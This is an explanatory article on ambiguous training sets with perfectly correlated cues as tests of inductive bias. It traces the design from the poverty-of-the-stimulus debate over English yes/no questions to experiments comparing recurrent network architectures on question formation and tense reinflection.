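# Ambiguous training sets with perfectly correlated cues as tests of inductive bias

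## What is an ambiguous-cue experiment?

An ambiguous-cue experiment tests how a learner generalises when its training data fit two patterns equally well. The experimenter trains the learner on examples in which two properties of the input always occur together, then tests it on new examples in which they don't. The training data favour neither property, so if the learner's answers follow one of them, the reason must lie elsewhere, and researchers look for it first in the learner. Psychologists and linguists developed the design to study people, and machine-learning researchers now use it to study neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts.

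McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, describe a version with a single training example. A learner hears a blue triangle called a "blick", which could mean "triangle" or "blue thing". Asking the learner whether a red triangle or a blue square is a blick would show whether they had gone by shape or by colour. Shape and colour are the *cues*, which are properties of the input that a learner could use to predict the label. Many papers call them "features" instead.

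A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one generalisation over another when the data fit both. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, and Gordon and desJardins start from his wording in their survey of methods for selecting biases. Rejecting "square" as the meaning of "blick" shows no bias, because the example rules that meaning out, but rejecting "blue thing" does, because the example fits it. Any finite set of examples leaves some choice of this kind open, so anything that generalises has an inductive bias. Researchers say a network "prefers" shape when its predictions follow shape more often than the rival cue.

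### The steps of the design

The experimenter first picks two cues. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) treats each cue as a function that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. In one of its pairs, h₁ returns 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, while h₂ returns 1 for a film review and 0 for a restaurant review. The learner must be able to use either cue, because otherwise the experiment can't show which one the learner prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) check this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with a *single-cue control*, a task in which only one of the cues predicts the label. They dropped a cue based on antonyms ("little" and "big" in the same sentence) because only one of their language models could learn it even when it was the only useful cue.

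The next step is to build the *ambiguous training set*, in which the two cues agree on every example. Si and colleagues write this as y = h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every text x with label y. Positive film reviews get the label 1, negative restaurant reviews get the label 0, and the set contains no negative film reviews or positive restaurant reviews. The two labels appear equally often, so a learner can't do well by always giving the same answer.

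"Training" can mean several procedures, and the bias being tested depends on which one is used. McCoy and colleagues start from random weights, so any bias comes from the network's design and the way they train it. Warstadt and colleagues start with a language model that has already been through *pretraining*, which is general training on a large body of text, and then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on the ambiguous task. The bias they test therefore includes whatever the model learned in pretraining. Si and colleagues don't change any weights. They put 16 labelled reviews, eight with each label, into a language model's prompt and ask it to label one more, so the prompt serves as the training set.

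The third step is to test the network on new examples like those in training, where the cues still agree. McCoy and colleagues trained several types of network to turn statements into questions. One type, a simple recurrent network without the component called attention, got fewer than half of the ordinary test sentences right, mainly because it confused words of the same part of speech. They set aside its results on the conflict cases as uninformative, since those results can't show which of two solutions a network found if it has not learned the task. Warstadt and colleagues built their conflict sentences from different templates than their training sentences, so they added a second check, on sentences from the new templates in which the cues agree. Failure on these would suggest that the network has trouble with the unfamiliar wording, regardless of the cue.

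The experimenter then tests the model on the *conflict set*, held-out cases for which h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x), such as positive restaurant reviews. (Papers also call it the "generalization set" or "disambiguating data".) For the question-forming networks, the conflict set contains statements like "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". A network that moves the main verb's auxiliary begins its question with "do", and one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "don't". McCoy and colleagues had planned to score whole questions, but they scored only the first word because most networks made unrelated errors later in the question. For most network types, that word was one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time.

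A *conflict-set score* is any number that summarises which cue the answers followed. Si and colleagues use the share of conflict cases on which the model's answer matches h₁. With two labels and two cues that always disagree, each answer matches exactly one cue, so the shares for h₁ and h₂ add up to 1 and only one needs to be reported. With more than two labels, an answer can match neither cue, so both shares have to be reported. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports them as *accuracy* and *texture-choice rate*.

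A classifier that cannot recognise shapes can get the same conflict-set score as one that recognises them well but relies on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) therefore proposes an image benchmark that measures a model's ability to recognise each cue separately from its preference between them.

The last step is to repeat the whole procedure with different *seeds*, the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and the order of its training examples. McCoy and colleagues ran each of their standard designs 100 times. For one design, the share of conflict questions beginning with the main auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in the seed, so a researcher who trained that network once could have reported either rule as its bias.

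Some studies also use a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to test what information they contain. A probe can show that a network detects a cue that does not affect its answers. The probe's own training data can also be made ambiguous, but this is a different experiment from training the network on ambiguous data. *Early Cue Precision* distinguishes the two: fitting a probe on a frozen network tests how easily a decision based on the shortcut cue can be read off the activations, but does not test how the network came to have them.

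### Two bits and four rules

The logic is easiest to see with the inputs stripped to two bits. Let cue A be 1 or 0, let cue B be 1 or 0, and let the training set contain only two kinds of example: A=1, B=1 with label 1, and A=0, B=0 with label 0. There are four possible inputs, and a rule has to assign 0 or 1 to each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. Each kind of training example fixes one output and so halves the number of rules left, from 16 to 8 and from 8 to 4. The survivors are these:

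| Rule | (1,1), in training | (0,0), in training | (1,0), conflict | (0,1), conflict | Conflict answers that match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, the average penalty for wrong answers on the training examples. Those examples include only (1,1) and (0,0), and all four rules give the correct output for both, so all four have a loss of zero. A million more examples of the same two kinds would not change this, and held-out examples of those kinds cannot separate the rules either. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out more generally that if we consider every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is below some small threshold, then by construction no sample from that distribution,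 whether for training or validation, gives grounds for picking one of them over another. Training still ends up at one of them, and which one depends on the starting weights, the network's design and the path that training takes through the possible weights.

The conflict inputs separate the four rules only if the test includes both. On (1,0), rule A and "A or B" both answer 1, while rule B and "A and B" both answer 0. An experimenter who tested only that cell would mistake a network that had learned "A or B" for one that had learned A. Adding (0,1) gives each rule its own pair of answers. Si and colleagues split 1,200 test cases evenly between the two cells, and Warstadt and colleagues also draw test sentences from both. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) holds out a single cell in order to compare answers to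 the same test item after several kinds of training, but as a result its score for cue preference does not distinguish a rule on one cue from a rule that combines two.

A paper that tests both cells also needs to report their scores separately, because different behaviours can produce the same average. The last column of the table gives 50% for both "A and B" and "A or B". A network that guessed at random would also score about 50%, as would a set of runs in which half the seeds produced rule A and half produced rule B. Si and colleagues correctly read a score of 0.5 as the absence of a strong bias towards either cue, but the scores for each cell and each run would show which of these cases had produced it.

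Real inputs allow far more than four rules. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the training points lie in two opposite quadrants and the test points in all four. Infinitely many straight lines divide the training points correctly. When the researchers trained one network with 20 outputs and pushed the outputs to disagree, they got 20 different lines spread across the range that the data allow. A network can also combine both cues instead of following one, which makes any conflict-set score harder to interpret.

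The scheme extends to more cues and more labels. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes images by, for example, size, shape and colour, with three values each. Of the 27 combinations, the training set contains only the three in which all the cues point to the same label. If small points to label 1, triangle to 2 and blue to 3, the network's answer for a small blue triangle shows which cue it used. The paper's score for each cue is averaged over all 27 combinations, including those from training, so a network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, even though it doesn't use shape at all. On the scale of Si and colleagues, the unused cue would score zero.

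### Perfect, partial and natural correlation

The ambiguous design requires the conflict cells to be empty during training. Many well-known benchmarks leave in a few conflict cases, which give evidence about which cue to follow. Two image studies vary how strongly the cues are correlated. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) sets the probability that two visual cues match anywhere from 0.1, where they are unrelated, to 1, where they are perfectly correlated, and *Early Cue Precision* does the same with the match between an object and its texture. Only the perfectly correlated setting is ambiguous, because even slightly lower settings include conflict cases.

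Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, shows why both cues need to predict the training labels equally well. In the original version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the label records whether the digit is below five, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one half of the training data and 20% in the other. A rule based on the digit can be right 75% of the time and a rule based on colour 85% of the time. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on a test set where the link between colour and label was mostly reversed. Because colour was the better predictor in training, a learner with no inductive bias towards it would also have learned to use it, though people often cite the result as evidence that networks favour colour.

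In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two bits, with labels of +1 and −1. Under squared-error loss, the best output for each combination of digit and colour is the average label of its images. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, images labelled +1 occur in proportion to 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 (the digit is right and the colour wrong), and images labelled −1 in proportion to 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The average label is (0.1125 − 0.2125) / 0.325, or about −0.31, so the best predictor follows colour. If the digit is wrong in only 10% of cases and the colour in 22.5% (the average of 20% and 25%), the output for the same combination becomes about +0.45, and the best predictor follows the digit. Under perfect correlation, both proportions are zero and the average is 0/0, so the data don't determine the output.

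In a second benchmark also called Colored MNIST, the digit is the better predictor. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, flip no labels, so the digit always predicts the label, while the colour matches it in 95% to 99.5% of training images. The networks still relied on colour. On a balanced test set, where every pairing of digit and colour is equally common, accuracy was 77.63% after training at the 95% setting and 35.34% at 99.5%. When the researchers made colour the target and the digit the misleading cue, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. They conclude that networks rely on a misleading correlated cue only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. A similar failure on the two datasets therefore supports quite different inferences.

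Partially correlated cues can be used to measure how strong a model's bias is. Warstadt and colleagues replace 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of an ambiguous training set with sentences that show which cue determines the label, and measure how much of this data a model needs before it switches cues. Dasgupta and colleagues show that training sets with the same correlation coefficient, 0.58 in their example, can still lead to different behaviour on the held-out cell, depending on which combinations they contain. In the two-bit table, for example, adding (0,1) with label 0 to the training set eliminates B and "A or B" and leaves A and "A and B", which disagree on the one cell still unseen.

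In natural data, researchers do not control how strongly cues are correlated. Cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand, but Lee and colleagues note that a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier. In their medical example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, which does not help patients who have not yet been treated. The strength of such a correlation is usually unknown, the two cues seldom predict the label equally well, and other cues may be correlated with both. Constructed training sets can also contain such additional cues. Scimeca and colleagues made age, gender and ethnicity agree perfectly in a set of face photographs, and the networks classified new photographs of the same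 kind without error, yet none of the three cues accounted for that accuracy. The researchers suspect that the networks used a fourth, unlabelled cue.

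## How did the design grow out of research on human learners?

The design grew out of a debate about how children learn grammar. From the 1960s on, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit more than one grammar, but that children still arrive at the same one. Critics disputed how much children hear, and experimenters avoided that dispute by writing the learner's input themselves.

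### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's standard case is the English yes/no question. Speakers form one by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "will", to the front of the sentence, so that "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?". In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) name the two rules that the question-forming networks could follow. The *hierarchical rule* moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary. The rules give the same question when a sentence has one auxiliary, but "My walrus that will eat can giggle" has a second one in the relative clause "that will eat". For this sentence, the hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which is not English.

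Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, count eight or nine works in which Chomsky used this case, starting in 1965. Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. Nearly all the yes/no questions that children hear fit both rules.
2. Only questions like "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" tell the rules apart, and children hear too few of them to learn from.
3. Children nevertheless come to use the hierarchical rule, without trying the linear one first.
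4. So something in the children, and not in what they hear, excludes the linear rule.
5. That something is innate knowledge about language.

Chomsky stated the claim about rarity strongly in a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980, saying that one could go over "a vast amount of data of experience without ever finding such a case". In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he described the innate knowledge as an instruction in the child's mind: "Construct a structure-dependent rule, ignoring all structure-independent rules." "Structure-dependent" is his term for rules stated over phrases and clauses, such as the hierarchical rule.

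If something in children excludes the linear rule, then children have an inductive bias. This does not establish that the bias is innate and specific to language, because a preference for one rule could also come from a general way of learning or from other things the child has already learned. An ambiguous-cue experiment can likewise show that a learner has a bias, but showing where the bias comes from requires more evidence.

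The linear rule is also only one of many rivals. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list others that fit simple questions just as well, such as moving the last auxiliary or moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A child who learned purely from examples would have to eliminate all of them.

### Testing children on the missing questions

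Chomsky said that "you can easily live your whole life without ever producing a relevant example". Pullum and Scholz noticed that if this is true, some adults might be using the linear rule without anyone having found out. Listening to ordinary talk can't settle the matter, so a researcher has to get people to produce questions that show which rule they use.

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested 30 children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months. One experimenter worked a Jabba the Hutt doll while the other showed the child a picture and gave a prompt such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The prompt keeps the word order of the statement, so the child has to decide which "is" to move to form the question. Jabba answered yes or no, and when the answer was appropriate the child pretended to feed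 him.

The first three questions were simple ones, to check that the children understood the game and could form a yes/no question. Only two of the 67 replies contained errors. Six test questions followed, each with a relative clause in the subject. The researchers expected to detect the linear rule in any child who had adopted it, because children's overgeneralisations tend to last. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, and children mostly ignore the corrections they get. An error like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" appears at about age three and can persist to seven.

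Of the children's 168 replies, 67 (40%) were ungrammatical. The 15 younger children got 62% wrong and the 15 older ones 20%. But none of the errors was the kind the linear rule predicts, such as "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?". Crain and Nakayama concluded that children never consider rules based on word order. They also tested the rule of moving the last auxiliary with one sentence, "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking", and 26 of 28 replies to it were correct.

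The test sentences leave some doubt about which rule the children followed. In five of the six, both auxiliaries were "is", so the question starts with the same word under either rule, and only the gap left behind shows which auxiliary moved. A child who says "Is the boy who is smoking is crazy?" has left no gap, so the reply fits both rules. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem in their network studies by testing only sentences whose two auxiliaries differ.

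Steven Pinker pointed out to Crain and Nakayama that a third cue was present. A relative clause usually contains information the listener already has, so a child who avoided moving words out of such clauses would have asked the same questions as one who followed the hierarchical rule. Crain and Nakayama accepted that their data could not exclude this. They suggested that the sentence "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" might do so, because it does not presuppose any particular boys, and guessed that children would handle it correctly.

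Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) ran new experiments of the same kind in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* The children occasionally moved the auxiliary out of the relative clause, and even at six and seven they got only about 65% of the complex questions right. This weakens the claim that children never try the linear rule, though such rare errors don't show that any child had adopted it.

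### Counting what children hear

Crain and Nakayama's result matters for the argument only if children don't hear questions that reveal the correct rule, and for two decades hardly anyone had checked whether they do. Pullum and Scholz searched a database of the *Wall Street Journal* and found such a question at the fifteenth question mark: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" It reveals the rule because "are" has moved past a subject that contains its own verb. They found others in scripts of television programmes popular with children. In transcripts of adults talking to a girl named Nina, they found three in a single session when she was just over two, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

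Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many of these deciding questions a child would hear. Betty Hart and Todd Risley's research had suggested that a child in an American family on welfare hears about 10 million words by the age of three, or 2.5 million utterances at four words each. About 30% of what parents say to children is questions, so the child hears 750,000 questions. If 1% of these are deciding questions, the child hears 7,500 of them. Even if that 1% is ten times too high, the child hears 750, and Pullum and Scholz asked why that would not be enough.

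Legate and Yang replied that the Nina session was the richest of 56. Among the 20,651 questions addressed to her in the whole set, they found no yes/no questions with an auxiliary inside the subject and 14 questions with "where" or "what" of the kind Pullum and Scholz had quoted, a rate of 0.068%. For a boy named Adam, the count was four in 8,889 questions, or 0.045%. Some of these may not help a child at all, because "what" can be read as the subject of "What's that you're drawing?", in which case no auxiliary has moved. The yes/no version seems to be even rarer. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney found one example in about three million utterances addressed to children.

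To judge whether such rates suffice, Legate and Yang looked for another two-way choice that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three, and linguists have argued that sentences beginning with "there", as in "there is a dog", show them that English requires a subject. Such sentences made up 140 of 11,214 adult utterances, about 1.2%. Children learning Dutch or German learn to put the verb second at about the same age, and the evidence for that rule is about as frequent. Legate and Yang wrote that the evidence for the question rule is 40 times scarcer. That figure holds if the 14 questions are counted as a share of all 46,499 sentences addressed to Nina (0.03%). Their share of questions alone, 0.068%, is about 18 times lower than 1.2%, but the 1.2% is a share of all utterances.

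The two sides are closer on the counts than their conclusions suggest. The Nina rate, applied to the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's estimate, gives about 510 deciding questions by the age of three, and the Adam rate gives about 340. Both are below the pessimistic figure of 750, but not by much. The two sides disagree about how many examples a learner needs, and neither has a theory that supplies the number. Legate and Yang acknowledge this, so they turned to a comparison with other rules. They assume that any two choices settled at the same age need evidence at the same rate. This assumption would fail if one of the choices were easier, or if the child could draw on related sentences as indirect evidence.

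More recent counts have not closed the gap. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.22% direct evidence for the question rule, more than twice the 0.1% ceiling it takes from Legate and Yang.

Hearing the right questions would not by itself refute the linear rule. The linguist Robert Freidin observed that a question like "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" shows only that English allows the main auxiliary to move, which is compatible with a rule that lets a speaker move any auxiliary. Crain and Nakayama similarly point out that a child could add the hierarchical rule and keep the linear one. In an artificial task, the experimenter can settle this by telling the learner that an answer is wrong, but children seldom get that information.

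### Early computer models

Other researchers asked whether a program with no built-in grammar could learn the hierarchical pattern. John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman (2001) trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict the next word in sentences that included no deciding questions. After a beginning like "Is the boy who", the network predicted "is" rather than "smoking", as the hierarchical rule requires. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen (2005) got a similar result with a much simpler program that counted how often words occur next to each other in speech to children. The program usually gave a correct question a higher probability than its linear-rule counterpart.

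Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues (2008) showed why this was weak evidence. The incorrect question "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" contains the pair "who smoking", which adults almost never say, while "who is" is common, partly because of ordinary questions such as "Who is that?". A program can therefore reject the incorrect question without representing clauses or even which auxiliary has moved. When Kam and colleagues tested other types of sentence, in which word pairs did not distinguish the correct question from the incorrect one, the success largely disappeared. McCoy and colleagues (2018) judged that this objection also undermined Lewis and Elman's conclusion.

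The test was meant to distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one, but frequent word pairs agreed with the hierarchical rule, giving the models an unintended cue, as the face photographs also seem to have done. Ambridge and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same models. If a network can avoid the linear error by tracking which words occur together, the fact that children avoid it is poor evidence that they know the hierarchical rule innately.

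Robert Frank and Donald Mathis (2007) ruled out this shortcut by having a network turn a statement into the corresponding question, so that its choice of auxiliary would show which rule it had learned. The results fit neither rule. The network's choice depended heavily on which auxiliaries the statement contained, as if "can" and "will" followed different grammars. A test with only a few auxiliaries could therefore have shown a clear preference for one rule by chance.

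Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) used a Bayesian learner, a program that weighs whole grammars against each other using probability. It ranks each grammar G, given the sentences D, by the product of two quantities:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

The prior, P(G), is larger for shorter grammars. The likelihood, P(D | G), is larger for grammars that make the observed sentences likely, which penalises a grammar that allows many sentences nobody says. A grammar that lists the sentences heard fits them perfectly but is very long, while one that allows any string of words is very short but fits badly. A hierarchical grammar does well on both measures because it describes a noun phrase once and reuses that description for subjects and objects, with or without a relative clause. Given speech addressed to a child, the learner preferred a hierarchical grammar to the linear alternatives.

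That result shows that a learner does not have to be told in advance to prefer hierarchy, and it is a reply to Chomsky's claim that children never consider linear rules. But the researchers supplied both kinds of grammar for the learner to choose from, so the result leaves open whether a learner could arrive at hierarchical grammars unaided, and where the capacity for them comes from.

These models were also hard to compare because they did different tasks. One predicted the next word, another scored finished sentences, another converted statements into questions, and another chose among grammars. Yang and colleagues attribute the mixed results of such studies largely to differences like these.

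### Ambiguous lessons for human learners

Meanwhile, some linguists had begun to test people whose input was easier to control. Yukio Otsu and K. Naoi studied eleven Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15 who could form simple yes/no questions in English but had not yet met relative clauses. Japanese marks such questions with a particle at the end, without changing the word order, so the pupils could not have taken the rule from their first language. When asked to form the deciding questions, one pupil moved the first auxiliary and three found ways to avoid the construction. Pullum and Scholz, who describe the study, call this unexpected if the innate bias also guides people learning a second language.

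For *Learning Phonology with Substantive Bias* (2006), Colin Wilson designed both the lesson and the test. He taught English-speaking adults a word game in which "k" changed to "ch" before certain vowels. One group heard the change only before a vowel like the one in "see", and another only before a vowel like the one in "say". Each lesson was ambiguous, because the change might apply before that vowel alone or before both. He then tested each group on the vowel its lesson had left out. People who had learned the change before the "say" vowel extended it to the "see" vowel, but those who had learned it before the "see" vowel mostly did not extend it to the "say" vowel.

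If people simply extended a pattern to similar sounds, both groups would have done so equally, because the similarity between the two vowels is the same in either direction. The difference between the groups matches a tendency across languages, where a change of this kind before the "say" vowel usually comes with the same change before the "see" vowel. Wilson traced the tendency to phonetics. "K" and "ch" sound more alike before the "see" vowel, so the change is smaller there. The bias he inferred is therefore about sound, and it need not be a rule of grammar.

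Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger (2014) applied the method to word order in *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*. They taught English speakers phrases with a noun followed by one modifier, such as "shoes blue" or "shoes these". These phrases show that modifiers follow the noun but not how to order two modifiers. A learner could keep the English order of the modifiers, giving "shoes these blue", or keep the adjective next to the noun, as in English "these blue shoes", giving "shoes blue these". The second order reflects the meaning, because "blue" combines with "shoes" first and "these" then picks out some blue shoes. Participants mostly chose the second order, although it reverses the English order of the modifiers.

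Research on word learning had already produced a similar design. In *The importance of shape in early lexical learning*, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a new object and gave it a made-up name. As with the "blick", the object's shape, size and texture all went with the name. The researchers then asked which other objects had the same name. Some of these matched the first object in shape but differed in size or texture, and others differed only in shape. All three age groups relied on shape more than on size or texture.

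The preference for shape was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds and much stronger in adults. Young children also relied on shape far more when they were extending a name to other objects than when the researchers asked them, without any name, which objects went together. Landau and colleagues concluded that the preference develops through learning words and does not come from how children see objects in general. An inductive bias can thus result from earlier learning, in children as in pretrained language models.

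### What the experimenter knows

The dispute over children's questions stalled partly because nobody has a full record of what any child has heard. Nina's 56 transcripts are a small sample of her first years, and each side had to estimate the rest. Wilson knew how often learners in his experiment met the withheld vowel during the lesson because he set the number to zero. An experimenter can also measure how much evidence is enough by adding deciding examples, as Warstadt and colleagues did with language models.

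The experimenter controls only the lesson, not what human participants already know. Wilson's participants had heard English for decades, and English has traces of the sound change he was teaching, as in "electric" and "electricity", where a "k" becomes an "s". Culbertson and Adger's participants already knew which modifiers belong closest to a noun. Both groups' choices on the withheld cases reflect the lesson and everything they already knew. A neural network that starts from random weights has no such prior knowledge, so the 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues could return to the walrus sentences and leave out exactly the questions that Chomsky had said children never hear.

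## Does architecture decide which grammatical rule a network learns?

A network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its parts, such as the mechanism that stores what it has read so far. Architecture strongly affects which rule a network learns, but the effect is hard to predict and often differs between grammatical tasks. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on the same ambiguous sentences, and in 2020 they repeated the comparison with more architectures and a second task.

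### The withheld questions

For the 2018 experiment, the researchers wrote an artificial grammar of English with a 66-word vocabulary and generated all their sentences from it. Each noun can have at most one modifier, either a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, but the grammar still allows more than 10¹⁵ sentences. They used 120,000 of these for training.

Each network learned two tasks, and a marker at the end of the sentence indicated which one applied. One task was to turn a statement into a question, and the other was to copy it unchanged. The researchers withheld one of the six combinations of task and sentence type:

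| Sentence type | Example | Copying | Forming a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | the newt can confuse my yak | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the object | the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the subject | the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak | in training | **withheld** |

In the first two rows, the main verb's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so only the withheld questions distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one.

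Copying is a *helper task*, a second task that exposes the network to the kind of input used in the conflict set. Without it, the training data would contain no relative clauses on subjects, and the network could fail on the withheld questions simply because they were unfamiliar. The copying examples include such sentences but don't show how to turn them into questions.

The language had two versions. One used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which stay the same whatever the subject is. The other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", the second auxiliary is "do" because it agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. Sentences like this show that agreement depends on sentence structure, but not how to form a question. The researchers expected this extra evidence to make networks more likely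 to learn the hierarchical rule.

### Six architectures and one scored word

All the networks were *recurrent*, meaning they update an internal state after each word they read. An encoder reads the statement, and a decoder starts from the encoder's final state and writes the output. McCoy and colleagues tried three types of *recurrent unit*, the component that computes each update: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory unit (LSTM). GRUs and LSTMs have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep, and SRNs don't. The team trained each type with and without *attention*, which lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every word instead of only the last one. Training each of these six architectures on each of two languages with 100 seeds produced 1,200 networks.

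Five of the six architectures got more than 94% of the ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, the best of them was the LSTM with attention, which got about 13% exactly right. Many of the errors were unrelated to the choice of rule. For example, given "my walrus who doesn't sleep does sleep", one network produced "does my walrus sleep sleep?", which starts with the correct auxiliary but omits "who doesn't".

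The researchers therefore scored only the first word, and only on sentences whose two auxiliaries differ. In the language with agreement, they also required both auxiliaries to match the subject. Otherwise, a network choosing between "do" and "does" for "my walrus" could have picked "does" because the noun is singular, without using any rule about clauses.

Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main verb's auxiliary. The GRU without attention began with the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time, and so did most LSTMs, although one LSTM with attention followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. The SRNs showed little preference and often began with an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence. Every architecture produced the main auxiliary significantly more often when trained on the language with agreement.

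First-word scoring makes the GRU with attention look more successful than it was. The researchers also sorted its outputs by which auxiliary the network had put at the front and which, if any, it had deleted, and could classify 65% of them this way. Summing their categories shows that 48% of all outputs began with the main auxiliary, but only 3% also deleted it from its original place, as the hierarchical rule requires. In 21%, the network put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted nothing ("could his newt who can giggle could swim"), a common error among children. In another 24%, it put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted the one in the relative clause ("could his newt who giggle could swim"), an error that Crain and Nakayama never observed in children. The network followed the linear rule throughout in 7% of outputs, more than twice the share in which it followed the hierarchical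 rule throughout.

The researchers also probed the encoder's final state. The probes could identify the main auxiliary in every architecture except the SRN with attention, where they did only slightly better than chance. So most of the networks that followed the linear rule had the information needed for the hierarchical one. In the GRU with attention, the probes did well on the main auxiliary but poorly on the sentence's fourth word and its subject noun, both of which a network can find by counting words. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this architecture succeeded by ignoring word order, not by representing structure better than the others. This suggestion is tentative because their probes didn't cover what the decoder obtained through attention.

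They concluded that a learner can arrive at the hierarchical hypothesis without an innate rule against linear ones. This counts against the strong form of Chomsky's argument, in which such a rule is necessary, but not against a milder form in which the learner needs some bias towards hierarchy. Networks have biases too, and nobody knew what the GRU's were.

### Why one task is not enough

A network that moves the main auxiliary may have a general bias towards hierarchical rules, or it may be responding to something particular to questions, such as the frequent word pairs that misled researchers about earlier computer models. In 2020 McCoy and colleagues therefore said that a network had a *hierarchical bias* only if it preferred the hierarchical rule on two different tasks, since a preference that depends on the details of one dataset probably wouldn't appear on both.

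Their second task was *tense reinflection*, or turning a past-tense sentence into the present tense. English past-tense verbs are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out the number from the rest of the sentence. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that makes the verb agree with its subject produces "swims", while one that makes it agree with the nearest noun produces "swim". The training set included present-tense outputs only for sentences where both rules give the same verb form, and copying was again the helper task. The researchers scored whether the main verb had the right form. Networks chose the right verb, whether singular or plural, at least 87% of the time, so most errors were in its number.

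They also distinguished two types of attention. In *location-based* attention, the decoder's own state determines which part of the sentence it attends to, regardless of what is there. In *content-based* attention, the decoder compares its state with the encoder's state at each word. The table gives the median over 100 seeds for nine combinations of recurrent unit and attention, and for two further architectures described below. "Ordinary test" is the share of complete outputs that were correct on new sentences like those in training. The other columns give the share of conflict cases on which the network followed the hierarchical rule.

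| Architecture | Questions: ordinary test | Questions: main auxiliary first | Tense: ordinary test | Tense: verb agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN, no attention | 0.00 | not informative | 0.00 | not informative |
| SRN, location-based | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SRN, content-based | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GRU, no attention | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| GRU, location-based | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
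| GRU, content-based | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| LSTM, location-based | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, content-based | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ON-LSTM | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tree-structured GRU | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On questions, two of the nine combinations preferred the main auxiliary: the GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention. Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's score and sharply lowered the GRU's, so neither the unit nor the type of attention determines the rule by itself. The 2018 study used location-based attention, and its GRU result might not have appeared with content-based attention.

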